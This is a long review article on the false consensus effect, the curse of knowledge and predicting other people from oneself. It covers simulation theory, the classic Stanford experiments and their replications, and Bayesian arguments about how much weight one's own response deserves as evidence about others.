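# False Consensus, the Curse of Knowledge and the Limits of Predicting Other People from Oneself

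## What it means to predict others from oneself

Self-projection is the practice of predicting another person's belief, knowledge, preference or action from one's own. A woman who recommends a film because she enjoyed it is projecting, and so is a voter who guesses the result of an election from how he plans to vote. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace social psychologists' study of the practice back to Katz and Allport, who noticed in 1931 that the more students admitted to cheating in an exam, the more cheating they expected of others. Some philosophers of mind hold that people understand each other mainly by consulting their own minds.

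Schroeder's handbook chapter *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* names two methods besides self-projection: applying a stereotype, and inferring what people think from what they do and say. Everyday guesses often mix all three, which makes self-projection hard to study, since a guess that matches the guesser's own view may have come from another method.

Suppose a cook has six people coming to dinner and cannot ask them what they like. She tastes the soup, finds it far too salty, and concludes that her guests would too. She is almost certainly right. Then she adds as much chilli as she likes herself. This guess is slightly off, because tolerance for chilli varies, and two of the guests leave half the bowl. For the main course she serves tripe, a favourite from her childhood, to people who grew up without it, and nobody eats it. Each time, she predicted her guests' tastes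 from her own. They resembled her closely in their taste for salt, roughly in their tolerance for chilli and hardly at all in their liking for tripe, but she could not tell this from her own reactions to the food.

### Two accounts of how people read minds

Simulation theory holds that people use their own mind as a working model of another mind. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal gave the theory its modern form in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, last revised 2017) gives the example of a chess player guessing her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and aims, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and predicts that the opponent will make it. Simulation theorists think that people by default attribute their own current thoughts and feelings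 to others, and that it takes effort to keep their own beliefs and wishes out of the simulation. The theory therefore predicts that people will mistakenly see others as too much like themselves, and its defenders cite how often this happens as evidence for it. *Factors that amplify and attenuate egocentric mentalizing* (2024), a review of the research on adults, describes a similar pattern. People often start from their own minds and rarely stop there, but the starting point often still influences the result. One explanation is anchoring and adjustment, in which people move away from their own view step by step and stop once the estimate seems plausible.

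Simulation is narrower than self-projection. A cook who assumes that her guests like tripe because she does is projecting but not simulating. If she had imagined trying tripe for the first time as an adult, she would have been simulating, and might have decided to serve something else.

According to theory-theory, the main rival, people apply a body of generalisations about how minds work, most of which they could not state. One might be that people who want something, and believe that a certain action will get it, will take that action, other things being equal. Some theory-theorists think that children arrive at these rules much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them; others think that much of the theory is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can work it out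 from aerodynamics, or build a model and watch what the model does.

A person who reasons from a theory can mispredict others without projecting her own view onto them, because the theory may be false. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2022), a review of research on seeing things from another's viewpoint, describes an experiment with two equally long lines on a wall, one of them nearer to an onlooker, to whom it therefore looks longer. About as many participants said that the farther line looked longer to the onlooker as said that it looked shorter, whereas participants who reported their own view would have called the lines equal. Samuel, Cole and Eacott suggest that some participants held mistaken beliefs about vision, for instance that the eye enlarges distant things to make up for the distance.

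Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is theory in disguise. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can only draw on what she knows of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman accepted the point about the bridge. They replied that a theory has to guide the simulation when the simulator and the target are radically different, but that when the two are relevantly similar, the simulator need only run the same process in herself. Predicting others from oneself depends on the same condition, that the two people are alike in the respect that matters, whether or not the reply rescues simulation theory as an account of the mind.

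Most theorists have since moved to hybrids of the two accounts, though they disagree about which part explains more. Heal confines simulation to reasoning. If a friend wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, one can predict what the friend will do by reasoning from the same desire and belief. But to predict how an unfamiliar drug will affect the friend, one needs to know what the drug does.

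In *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of simulation and theorising in the brain. They scanned 24 students in Salzburg while the students guessed which of two colours a typical student, or a typical retiree, would prefer. Half of the pairs were shades of one colour, a difference that is hard to put into words, so the researchers expected these pairs to favour simulation over theory. Regions along the midline of the brain, which earlier work had tied to thinking about oneself, responded more when the students judged another student than when they judged a retiree, whichever kind of colour pair they saw. Other areas showed a pattern that looked more like theorising. The researchers concluded that people use both strategies at once. The sample is small, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of a mental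 strategy, so the result favours a hybrid but gives little indication of how much each strategy contributes. Most of the experiments on error avoid this problem by measuring people's estimates, whatever process produced them.

### What people project

The cook can project several kinds of thing, and these projections go wrong for different reasons. Suppose she would choose fish over lamb and expects most of the guests to do the same. She is projecting a response. If she guesses that 70% of them would agree with her, that guess is a consensus estimate, which is an estimate of the share of a group who have a given response. She can project beliefs and opinions in the same way. Researchers can count how many people in the group share the response and compare the estimate with the count.

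She also knows that the green sauce is ferociously hot, and passes it down the table without warning anyone. Here she is projecting her knowledge onto the guests. Even if they closely resemble her in taste and temperament, that does not help, because they lack a piece of information that she has. Developmental psychologists test for a simple version of this mistake with the false-belief task. A child watches Sally put chocolate in a box and leave the room. Anne then moves it to the cupboard, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. Schroeder reports that children under about four tend to say the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Adults seldom make such an obvious mistake, but they often struggle to set aside what they know when they judge what a less-informed person thinks. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge.

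Finally, the cook has been tasting all afternoon, is no longer hungry, and makes too little food. She has projected a temporary feeling onto her guests. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, argue from two experiments that people predict others' feelings in two steps. They predict how they themselves would feel and choose in the other situation, then adjust for the ways in which the other person seems different. So the cook can go wrong in the first step, by misjudging how hungry she herself would be after a long drive. The empathy gap is the term for errors that come from one's own current state.

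The border between false consensus and the empathy gap is not sharp, since a liking for fish is both a preference and a response. In practice, researchers separate the two by experimental design. To study consensus, they ask participants how many people share a response. To study the empathy gap, they put participants in different states, or ask them to imagine such states, and compare their predictions.

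### Three tests for error

Psychologists use the phrase egocentric bias loosely. Wundrack, Prager and colleagues (2018), in *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, give the example of someone who cherishes a tidy workspace and mistakenly assumes that the colleagues do too. That person is wrong, but it does not follow that the reasoning was bad. In the stricter sense an estimate shows egocentric bias only when it leans further towards oneself than the evidence warrants. Three separate questions are in play, and a good deal of the argument in this field comes from answering one of them with data that bear on another:

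1. Gap: do people who differ from each other give different estimates?
2. Miss: do the estimates miss the truth?
3. Excess: do the estimates lean on the self more than the evidence warrants?

Two members of a walking club, one who likes hot food and one who doesn't, are planning its annual dinner, and each has to guess how many of the 100 members like hot food. They know only that 70 members in 100 like it in half of all such clubs, and 30 in the other half. Each planner's own taste is therefore evidence about the club. The planner who likes hot food has a 70% chance of belonging to a club of the first kind, so her best estimate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. The same calculation gives the other planner 42. If 70 members do in fact like hot food, the first estimate is 12 too low and the second is 28 too low.

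| How the two planners estimate | Estimate of the one who likes it | Estimate of the one who does not | Gap | Miss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives own taste its proper weight | 58 | 42 | 16 | 12 and 28 | none |
| Each assumes the club shares own taste | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 and 40 | 12 each |
| Each ignores own taste | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 and 20 | 8 too little each |

Two planners who reason perfectly from their own tastes still disagree by 16 points, estimating 58 and 42 when the true figure is 70. The planner who jumps straight to 70 is right by luck, because her own taste justified an estimate of only 58. The two who ignore their own tastes agree on 50, which is 20 points too low, and they discard evidence that would have brought the estimates of 70 of the 100 members closer to the truth.

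The best-known experiments on consensus are in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), by Ross, Greene and House. They defined the effect in relative terms, saying that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few would join him, they pointed out, but he should think it less odd than the rest of us do. In one study, 80 Stanford students read about a course in which the class could vote for individual or group papers, and 64 of them (80%) said they would choose individual papers. On average, these students estimated that 67.4% would choose individual papers, while those who preferred group papers estimated 45.9%.

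The two groups' estimates differed by more than 21 points. The majority underestimated how many students shared its choice by nearly 13 points, while the minority overestimated, guessing that 54.1% would want group papers when 20% did. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as people overestimating how many others share their views. By that definition, the majority, four students in five, showed the opposite on average. The gap also does not show whether students gave their own choices too much weight, because the figures do not show how much weight those choices deserved.

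Outside a made-up example like the walking club, nobody knows exactly what estimate is warranted. Krueger and Clement get round this by looking at many items at once. A person who gives her own responses the right weight will still be wrong about single items, but on average her errors should be unrelated to what she likes. Krueger and Clement imagine four film actors, two liked by 70% of filmgoers and two liked by 30%. Someone who likes both popular actors and one of the unpopular ones might guess 80% for each actor she likes and 20% for the other, or she might guess 60% and 40%. Both sets of guesses match her own tastes perfectly and correlate equally well with the true figures, at .58. But the bolder guesses are too high for all three actors she likes and too low for the one she doesn't, and the correlation between her liking and her error is .66. With the cautious guesses it is −.17,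 which means she has given her own responses too little weight.

The method gave mixed results when applied to real answers. Krueger and Clement had 122 students at Brown University say whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory and estimate how many people in general would agree. On average, the students' own answers correlated .35 with their estimates and .16 with their errors, which was still reliably above zero. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had found that 65% of his subjects would have predicted other people's attitudes better by giving their own more weight. People can give their own answers too much weight or too little, and which error is more common seems to depend on whom they are judging and what else they know.

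Early writers on the risks of AI, including Yudkowsky (2008), held that consulting one's own mind works for predicting humans but fails for predicting machines. Experiments on self-projection provide evidence on how far the claim about humans holds.

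## The false consensus effect

By Ross and colleagues' definition, the false consensus effect occurs whenever people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who choose differently. Neither group has to think it is the majority or overestimate anything. In their example, abusive parents and other parents might all underestimate how common child abuse is, and the effect would still be present if the abusive parents gave the higher estimate.

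### The original experiments

In the first of their four studies, 320 Stanford students each read one of four stories, including the one about the vote on term papers. Each story ended in a choice between two actions. Before saying what they would do themselves, the students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and the two figures had to add up to 100.

In another story, a man asks a shopper whether she likes the supermarket she is leaving, and she says she does. He then tells her that a video crew has filmed her and asks her to sign a release so that the chain can use the film in a television commercial. The 53 students who would sign estimated that 75.6% of their peers would sign too, while the 27 who would refuse estimated 57.3%. The refusers thought they were in the minority, but they still showed the effect because they expected more of their peers to refuse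 than the signers did.

In a third story, police had clocked a driver at 38 miles per hour in a 25-mile zone. The ticket gave the right speed but got other details badly wrong, and the driver could either pay $20 by post or contest the charge in court. Students who would pay estimated that 71.8% of their peers would also pay, while students who would go to court estimated that 51.7% would pay. The students who would go to court made up 54% of the sample, but they estimated that only 48.3% of their peers would make the same choice. The gap between the two groups' estimates averaged 17 points over the four stories and was smallest, at about nine points, in a story about a referendum on the space programme.

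In the second study, 80 students placed themselves in one of two categories on each of 35 items, such as shy or not shy, and estimated how many college students in general belonged to each. One item, on whether President Nixon would be removed from office, became unusable during the study. On 32 of the other 34, students who placed themselves in a category estimated that it was more common than the other students did. Some of the widest gaps were on political forecasts. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students expected the same, while those who did not expect it estimated that 34.6% did. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. The gaps were small for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching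 television, and nearly half of the 32 differences were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

Saying that one would go to court over a $20 ticket has no consequences, so the last two studies used a single request that 104 students only read about and another 80 actually received. An experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to note how passers-by reacted. Anyone could refuse and still get the course credit. Among the students who only read about the request, those who would wear the board estimated that 61.4% would agree, and those who would not estimated 30.4%. When the request was real, 48 of the 80 students agreed. They estimated that 62.2% would do so, while the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. On average, each group expected most people to make the same choice it had.

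In the real experiment, the wearers' and refusers' estimates were 17.5 points apart with the message "Eat at Joe's" and 40 points apart with "Repent".

### Seeing character in other people's choices

Ross and colleagues also predicted that people would think a choice unlike their own reveals more about the personality of whoever makes it. To test this, they had students rate the sort of person who would make a given choice on traits such as shyness and cooperativeness. On each scale, zero meant average and 50 in either direction meant certainly, and probably very much, above or below average. The researchers then added up the distances from zero, ignoring direction, so a high total meant that the rater had strong opinions about what such a person was like.

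In the real sandwich-board experiment, the students read made-up lists of the likes and dislikes of two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the board and one who had refused, and then rated both people on eight traits. Refusers gave the wearer an average total of 139.7 and the other refuser 106.8. Wearers rated the two nearly the same, giving the wearer 120.1 and the refuser 125.3. The refusers seem to have thought that it takes an unusual person to walk around campus in a sandwich board, while the wearers seem to have found neither decision unusual.

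The personality ratings were closely related to the consensus estimates. When the researchers controlled for these estimates, the students' own choices no longer had a reliable effect on their ratings, except in the supermarket and term-paper stories. The likely reason is that an action looks like a sign of character largely because it looks rare. Ross and colleagues thought this might help explain Jones and Nisbett's 1972 claim that people attribute their own behaviour to circumstances and other people's to personality. Other people act differently from us in many situations, and if each difference looks odder than it is, they will seem to have more pronounced personalities than we do.

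### Later tests

In a 1985 meta-analysis, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the effect from 23 studies. The average effect was moderate, a correlation of .31 between people's own responses and their estimates. Zubrod and colleagues report that the effect varied with the number of choices participants had to make and with the order of the questions. They advise researchers who want the largest effect to ask for few choices and to ask for the estimates first.

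A meta-analysis of published work can exaggerate an effect, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) avoided this problem by repeating 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, using methods that other researchers had reviewed in advance. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original studies. The median Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Only 15 of the 28 findings were statistically significant in the original direction.

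The false consensus effect was one of the few effects that were larger in replication than in the original study. Among the 7,205 people given the supermarket story, those who would sign estimated that 69.2% of others would too, while those who would not sign estimated 43.4%. The effect size (d) was 1.18, compared with 0.99 in 1977. Among the 7,827 people given the traffic-ticket story, the estimates were 72.5% and 48.8%, and d rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

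The effect also appears outside hypothetical stories. Nelson (2014), in *You know what's on our shopping list*, describes a survey in which he and Minah Jung asked 397 people whether they had bought each of 18 products on their last trip to the supermarket, and how many of the other respondents had. For every product, buyers gave a higher estimate than non-buyers. Buyers of laundry detergent thought that 69% of the others had bought it, and non-buyers thought that 29% had. The true figure was 42%. Yet when Nelson and Jung averaged everyone's estimates for each product, the averages correlated .95 with the true figures, because the errors of buyers and non-buyers mostly cancelled out. A group can therefore show a large false consensus effect and still collectively have a very good idea of which products are popular.

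A gap between buyers' and non-buyers' estimates also does not show that either group reasoned badly, since a person's own purchases are some evidence of what others buy.

### Why the estimates differ

Several explanations have been around since 1977, when Ross and colleagues sketched most of them, and they need not exclude each other.

People tend to know others who share their background, interests and outlook, so anyone who judges the country by her friends will overestimate how many people are like her. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, tested this with 104 people recruited online. They asked about ten characteristics, including smoking and belief in God, and had each person estimate how common these were among their acquaintances and in the United States. The gap between the national estimates of people with and without a characteristic correlated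 at .89 with the gap between their estimates for acquaintances. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same people gave both sets of estimates, and somebody who projects her opinions onto the nation may well project them onto her friends.

Experiments on social media avoid that difficulty by controlling what people see. Luzsa and Mayr (2021), as described by Zubrod and colleagues, showed participants news feeds that agreed with them to varying degrees. People who saw a lot of agreement, with visible "likes", overestimated public support for their own opinion, although those with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical of such cues. The influence seems modest outside the laboratory. Bunker and Varnum (2021) found that heavier users of social media showed a stronger false consensus effect for political attitudes, personality traits and social motives, but the relationship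 was weaker than laypeople expected.

Contact with similar people is a less natural explanation for false consensus about characteristics that anyone can see. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about height and weight, among other things, and offered £5 if a randomly chosen answer came within 10% of the truth. Tall students still gave higher estimates of the student body's height than short students did. Students near the average judged their position about right, while those at the extremes overestimated how many others were like them. Proto and Sgroi still suggest a role for social circles, in which people learn from a close group of similar acquaintances and fail to allow for the similarity, treating each friend as independent evidence.

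A second explanation is that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who would refuse to wear a sandwich board can easily picture refusing but may find it hard to picture agreeing, so agreement seems rare. The evidence for this explanation is thin, and the effect is hard to separate from that of selective contact, because people often recall most easily the behaviour they see most. Proto and Sgroi tested a related possibility, that everyone overcounts conspicuous people such as the very tall or the very left-wing. They asked students to describe the top and bottom tenth of the student body on each characteristic, and found no sign of such overcounting except for people on the far right. That rules out one role for memory, but leaves open whether people's own choices come to mind too easily.

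Self-esteem might also contribute to the effect, since it is reassuring to believe that one's choices are normal. If people raised their estimates to justify themselves, the effect should be stronger when they declare their choice first, because they would then have a choice to justify. Mullen's meta-analysis did not support that prediction. The Warwick students' answers suggest that the effect also persists when it costs people money. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) cites a study by Mullen in which avoiding the bias could have helped people win thousands of dollars in cash and prizes. These findings make self-esteem an unlikely explanation for estimates about bread or detergent, though it could still matter where people care deeply about being in the majority, as they may in politics.

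The best experimental evidence supports a different explanation, that people interpret the same question differently without realising it. One item in the 1977 study was whether students preferred Italian or French films. A student who thinks of spaghetti westerns may choose Italian, and one who thinks of long dramas about aristocrats may choose French. Each assumes that other students have the same films in mind, and so concludes that most of them would agree.

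Thomas Gilovich tested this idea in the four studies of *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). He found larger effects on items that left more room for interpretation, and a general version of a question produced a larger effect than a specific version of the same question. People who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, in ways that fitted their choices, and when Gilovich led people to interpret the options in the same way, they tended to choose alike. Because he varied the wording himself, the difference between the two versions does not depend on people mostly knowing others like themselves. The studies also suggest that some apparent misjudgments of other people come from not realising that they interpret the question differently.

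Ross and colleagues pointed out that real situations are ambiguous too. A student who expected her friends to ridicule her for wearing the board, and who thought the experimenter's disappointment would matter little, would refuse and expect others to refuse. Another student might expect little ridicule and worry more about disappointing the experimenter, so she would agree and expect others to agree. Each predicts how people would respond to the situation as she sees it, and she has no obvious reason to suspect that others see it differently.

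### Pluralistic ignorance and false uniqueness

Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with false consensus. It occurs when a group misjudges its own opinion, often because people who hold the majority view do not realise how many others share it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a survey of several countries in which people who believed in climate change underestimated how common pro-climate views were in every country surveyed except Indonesia, by as much as 14.5 percentage points in Brazil. Telling them the true figure made them slightly more willing to express their opinion, but no more willing to change how they lived.

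Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus can occur together, though they may look like opposites. Pluralistic ignorance is a difference between a group's estimate and the truth, while false consensus is a difference between the estimates of people who disagree. In a national survey after the 2020 presidential election, Weinschenk and colleagues (2021) found that 89% of Americans supported a peaceful transfer of power, but that on average they thought only 67% did. People's own views were still strongly linked to their estimates of the public's view. If, for instance, supporters had guessed 70% and everyone else 43%, the average would have been 67%. Both groups would have greatly underestimated support, and their estimates would still have differed by 27 points.

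Australians' estimates of each other's views on climate change show a similar mixture. According to Geiger and colleagues, Australians thought that only a minority of their compatriots attributed climate change to natural causes, and only a minority to human causes, when each view was held by a majority or close to it. They also greatly overestimated how many people denied that the climate was changing, and sceptics overestimated the number most.

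In false uniqueness, the reverse of the false consensus gap, people who hold a view give lower estimates of how common it is than people who do not hold it. Suls and Wan proposed in 1987 that it serves self-esteem, since people like to think their good habits are rare, but their later work gave the idea inconsistent support. Some researchers use the term for a different comparison, between people's estimates and the true figure, which can cause confusion. By that measure, a majority that underestimates its own size shows false uniqueness even if the minority's estimate of that size is lower still.

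### How the question affects the result

Galesic and colleagues found that the same characteristic could show false consensus or false uniqueness depending on how they asked the question. One of the ten characteristics they studied was having been without money for food in the past year. People who had been in that position showed false uniqueness when they estimated how many others had, but false consensus when they estimated how many had not or gave both figures.

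Their explanation is that people go through their acquaintances and forget some of them. Suppose that 40% of smokers' acquaintances smoke, that 20% of non-smokers' acquaintances do, and that everybody recalls only 80% of the relevant acquaintances. A smoker asked for the share of smokers will say 0.8 × 40 = 32%. Asked instead for the share of non-smokers, she will say 0.8 × 60 = 48%, from which a researcher would infer that she thinks 52% of people smoke. If she has to give both figures and make them add up to 100, forgetting reduces both by the same proportion, and she ends up at 40%. Non-smokers' answers shift in the same way. The figures for the two circles are invented, but the formula comes from Galesic and colleagues, who also simulated 80% recall and a 20-point difference between circles.

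| What each person estimates | Smokers' figure for smokers | Non-smokers' figure for smokers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares, adding up to 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The share of smokers | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| The share of the group they do not belong to | 52 | 16 | 36 |
| The share of their own group | 32 | 36 | −4 |

People's acquaintances and memories stayed the same from one row to the next, but the gap ranges from 36 points of false consensus to slight false uniqueness. Most researchers have used one of the first two kinds of question, which give similar answers. Galesic and colleagues think this is partly why the effect has seemed so robust.

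Their simulated gaps followed a very similar pattern to the real ones. However, the sample was small, and as they acknowledge, the model leaves out some things people do, such as giving less extreme estimates for the country than for their friends. The model also does little to undermine the original experiments. The supermarket and traffic ticket stories asked for both percentages, and with that question forgetting cancels out, so only the difference between the two groups' acquaintances remains in the model.

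### Voters and political elites

Political opinion is useful for studying the effect because pollsters measure what the public thinks and mistakes about it can have consequences. *False consensus beliefs and populist attitudes* (Steiner, Landwehr and Harms, 2026) uses a 2021 survey of more than 4,000 adults in Germany. Respondents gave their own position on seven proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich and abolishing the right to asylum, and estimated what percentage of people in Germany favoured each. On all seven, opponents estimated less support than supporters did, and undecided people's estimates were in between.

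Steiner and colleagues tested whether false consensus contributes to populism. Someone who wrongly thinks that most citizens share her opinions will see a government that ignores those opinions as one that ignores the people. For each respondent, they averaged the errors that leaned towards the respondent's own side. This average had a correlation of .42 with scores on a scale of populist attitudes from a later wave of the survey.

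That figure needs some care because people with unpopular opinions have more room to err in their own favour. Only 17% of respondents wanted to abolish the right to asylum, so an opponent could underestimate support by at most 17 points, while a supporter could overestimate it by more than 80. After Steiner and colleagues controlled for respondents' positions on the issues, age, education and other characteristics, the association fell to .12 in standardised terms but remained statistically reliable. Causation could run in either direction. Populists may like to think that the people are on their side, and populist politicians often tell their supporters so.

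Politics may also give people a motive to overestimate how many others agree with them. Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir (2024), in *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform*, studied the dispute over the Israeli government's plan to limit the Supreme Court's power. They argue that supporters and opponents each had a motive to believe that most other people were on their side. People who mostly talk to those who agree with them could form the same belief without wishful thinking.

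The false consensus effect also appears among people whose work involves knowing what the public wants. *The people think what I think* (Furnas and LaPira, 2024) studied Americans who influence policy without standing for election, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. These unelected elites misjudged public opinion in the direction of their own views, whereas earlier research had found that elected politicians think the public more conservative than it is. *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues for the Institute for Replication, which checks published findings, reports the size of the error. Elites who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support by about ten points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about ten points. The resulting gap of some 20 points is slightly larger than the one between Stanford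 students who disagreed about appearing in a supermarket commercial.

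## When one's own response is good evidence about others

The 20-point gap between elites who support a policy and those who oppose it need not reflect bad judgment, because each side has its own opinion as evidence, as the walking club's two planners did.

*A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates this objection, which Dawes first raised in 1989, with the example of a bag of red and blue chips. Two people guess what share of the chips are blue, and then one draws a blue chip and the other a red one. If neither changes her guess, neither has learned anything from the draw. By the same reasoning, they would learn nothing from each later chip, even after drawing 100,000. Since people can learn about a bag from 100,000 chips, they must be able to learn a little from one.

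A person's own response can be evidence about others even though it is not a random draw from the group. Dawes argued that a Stanford student deciding whether to wear a sandwich board has no reason to think she is a worse guide to other students than the previous participant. If hearing that the previous student agreed would raise her estimate of how many others would agree, then finding that she would agree herself should raise it too. This holds only while she does not know how typical she is, since a student who knows she is unusually shy has reason to discount her own refusal.

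Some of his colleagues accepted the argument only for tiny groups, in which each member's response visibly changes the total. He thought they were looking for a cause when a correlation was enough. The student is more likely to agree to wear the board in a group where most people would agree, so the student's choice is evidence about the others even though it does not influence them.

Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, extends this reasoning to beliefs about what others expect. Two tourists must choose between two dishes that neither has seen before. If one thinks dish A looks better, she should expect the other to prefer A, and to expect the same of her. Economists who run experiments often find that people's choices correlate with their beliefs about what others will do or expect, and some conclude that the beliefs cause the choices. Vanberg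 warns that the same pattern would appear if people chose purely by taste and then reasoned correctly from their own taste to everyone else's. How much such reasoning can justify a difference in beliefs between people with different tastes depends on what they know beforehand.

### How large the gap should be

Suppose a student has no idea how many of her peers would wear a sandwich board, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. Her best estimate is 50%. If she finds that she would wear the board herself, she should give more weight to the higher shares, because she is twice as likely to be willing if 80% of students are willing as she is if 40% are. Her best estimate, the average of the possible shares weighted by their new probabilities, then rises to two thirds. If she finds that she would refuse, it falls to one third.

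Krueger and Clement recount that Dawes compared this calculation with the results of the sandwich-board study by Ross and colleagues. Participants who agreed to wear the board estimated that about 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated about 33%. Both estimates are close to what the calculation warrants, and the gap between them is slightly smaller than it should have been.

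Few people start out with no idea at all, however, and the same reasoning works for any starting belief. Let m be the average of the shares a person considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and let V be their variance, the average squared distance from m. If she says yes, every possible share p gains weight in proportion to p. Her new estimate is the average of p² divided by m, and since the average of p² is m² + V, this comes to m + V/m. If she says no, each share gains weight in proportion to 1 − p, and the estimate is m − V/(1 − m). Subtracting one from the other gives the warranted gap:

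V/(m(1 − m))

When every share is equally likely, m is 1/2 and V is 1/12, so the gap is 1/3, or 33 points. Someone who has noticed that few questions divide people more unevenly than 80 to 20 might instead assume that the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 80%. Her m is still 1/2, but V is only 0.03, so the gap falls to 12 points. She should estimate that 56% of people would say yes if she says yes herself, and 44% if she says no.

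At one extreme, V is zero. A man who knows that about 10% of people are left-handed should give that estimate whether or not he is left-handed himself, because he learns nothing about the proportion from his own handedness. At the other extreme are reactions that nearly everyone in a group shares, such as finding a soup far too salty. A cook may not know beforehand how her guests will react, but if she knows that they will nearly all react alike, she can be almost certain of their reaction once she has tasted the soup herself. The formula implies that an unexpected response should move an estimate further than an expected one. If m is 20% and V is 0.02, a person who says yes should raise the estimate to 30%, while one who says no should lower it only to 17.5%.

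Whether the students in the 1977 study relied too much on their own choices depends on what they believed beforehand, which nobody measured. Across the four stories, the estimates of students who made opposite choices differed by 17 points on average. That is about half the gap that complete ignorance of other people's choices would justify, but five points more than would be justified if the students already believed that between 20% and 80% of people would choose each option. The same doubt applies to the gaps of around 25 points in the large replication of the supermarket and traffic-ticket stories.

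The warranted gap also shrinks as people learn what others have chosen. Someone who began with no idea what share of people would say yes, and has seen n responses including her own, k of them yes, should estimate that share as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table applies this rule to two people who have also learned that some randomly chosen others all agreed to wear the board.

| Others who agreed | Estimate of someone who would agree (%) | Estimate of someone who would refuse (%) | Warranted gap (points) |
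|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 83 | 67 | 17 |
| 20 | 96 | 91 | 4 |

Once someone has learned the choices of 20 other people, their own choice is one response among 21 and should hardly change their estimate. The gap between the estimates of people who chose differently depends only on how many others they have learned about, not on whether those others agreed. Knowing how questions usually divide people has a similar effect to learning some of their choices. The 12-point gap is about what would remain after people who started with no idea had learned the choices of five others.

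### Two ways to define the error

Psychologists answered Dawes by pointing out that people's errors tend to lean towards their own response, which looks like evidence of bias. He replied that on any single question the errors of perfect reasoners would also lean towards their own response, and he gave a small example. Three people answer two questions. One says yes to the first question, and the other two say yes to the second. They know that one third said yes to one question and two thirds to the other, but not which is which. By the formula, each should estimate that 56% said yes to a question if she said yes to it herself, and 44% if she said no.

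On the first question the true share is 33%. The person who said yes overestimates it by 22 points, and the two who said no overestimate it by 11 points each. On the second the true share is 67%, so the two who said yes underestimate it by 11 points each and the one who said no underestimates it by 22. On both questions, those who said yes gave higher estimates than those who said no. But the errors that go with yes answers (+22, −11 and −11) add up to zero over the two questions, and so do the errors that go with no answers. The reasoning is useful but does not help much in this case, where the typical error is about 16 points, compared with 17 if everyone had said 50%.

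Krueger and Clement's test relies on this cancelling. It correlates a person's answers to many items with her errors in predicting other people's answers. They call a positive correlation a truly false consensus effect.

The economists Engelmann and Strobel (2012), in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly*, count the consensus effect as truly false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same population. In practice, they compare people who know the same set of choices, their own included. These people have the same evidence, so their predictions about others should be the same.

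The two tests can disagree. A woman who gives equal weight to her own choice and a stranger's, but far too much to both, passes Engelmann and Strobel's test and fails Krueger and Clement's. If she gives her own choice too little weight, and the stranger's even less, she fails the first and passes the second. Researchers can use Engelmann and Strobel's test without knowing the true shares, but participants must know something about others' choices. Krueger and Clement's test works when participants know nothing about others, provided that researchers know the true shares for many items. However, it penalises people for being unusual even when they had no way to know that they were. This matters little when the participants are a fair sample of the group they are judging, because the unusual and the typical balance out, but Krueger and Clement asked students at Brown University about people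 in general.

### Warnings, feedback and strangers

In their experiment with 122 students and 40 personality statements, Krueger and Clement also tried to remove the bias. They warned one group that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others agree, and that people who disagree usually underestimate it. They showed a second group the true percentage after each estimate, gave a third both the warning and the feedback, and gave a fourth neither. Averaged over the statements, the gap between the estimates of students who agreed and those who disagreed was 12.7 points with neither, 12.0 with the warning, 10.9 with feedback and 9.1 with both. These differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The correlation between students' answers and their errors did not fall either.

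Feedback reduced the students' average error from about 22 points to about 19, mainly because they learned that their estimates were too extreme.

The students' estimates contained very little information about the public apart from their own answers. The estimates' correlation with the true percentages averaged only .07, and it fell to .01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of those answers. The answers themselves correlated .18 with the true percentages. On average, a student who gave one figure for every statement she agreed with and a lower one for all the rest would have tracked public opinion better than the students did.

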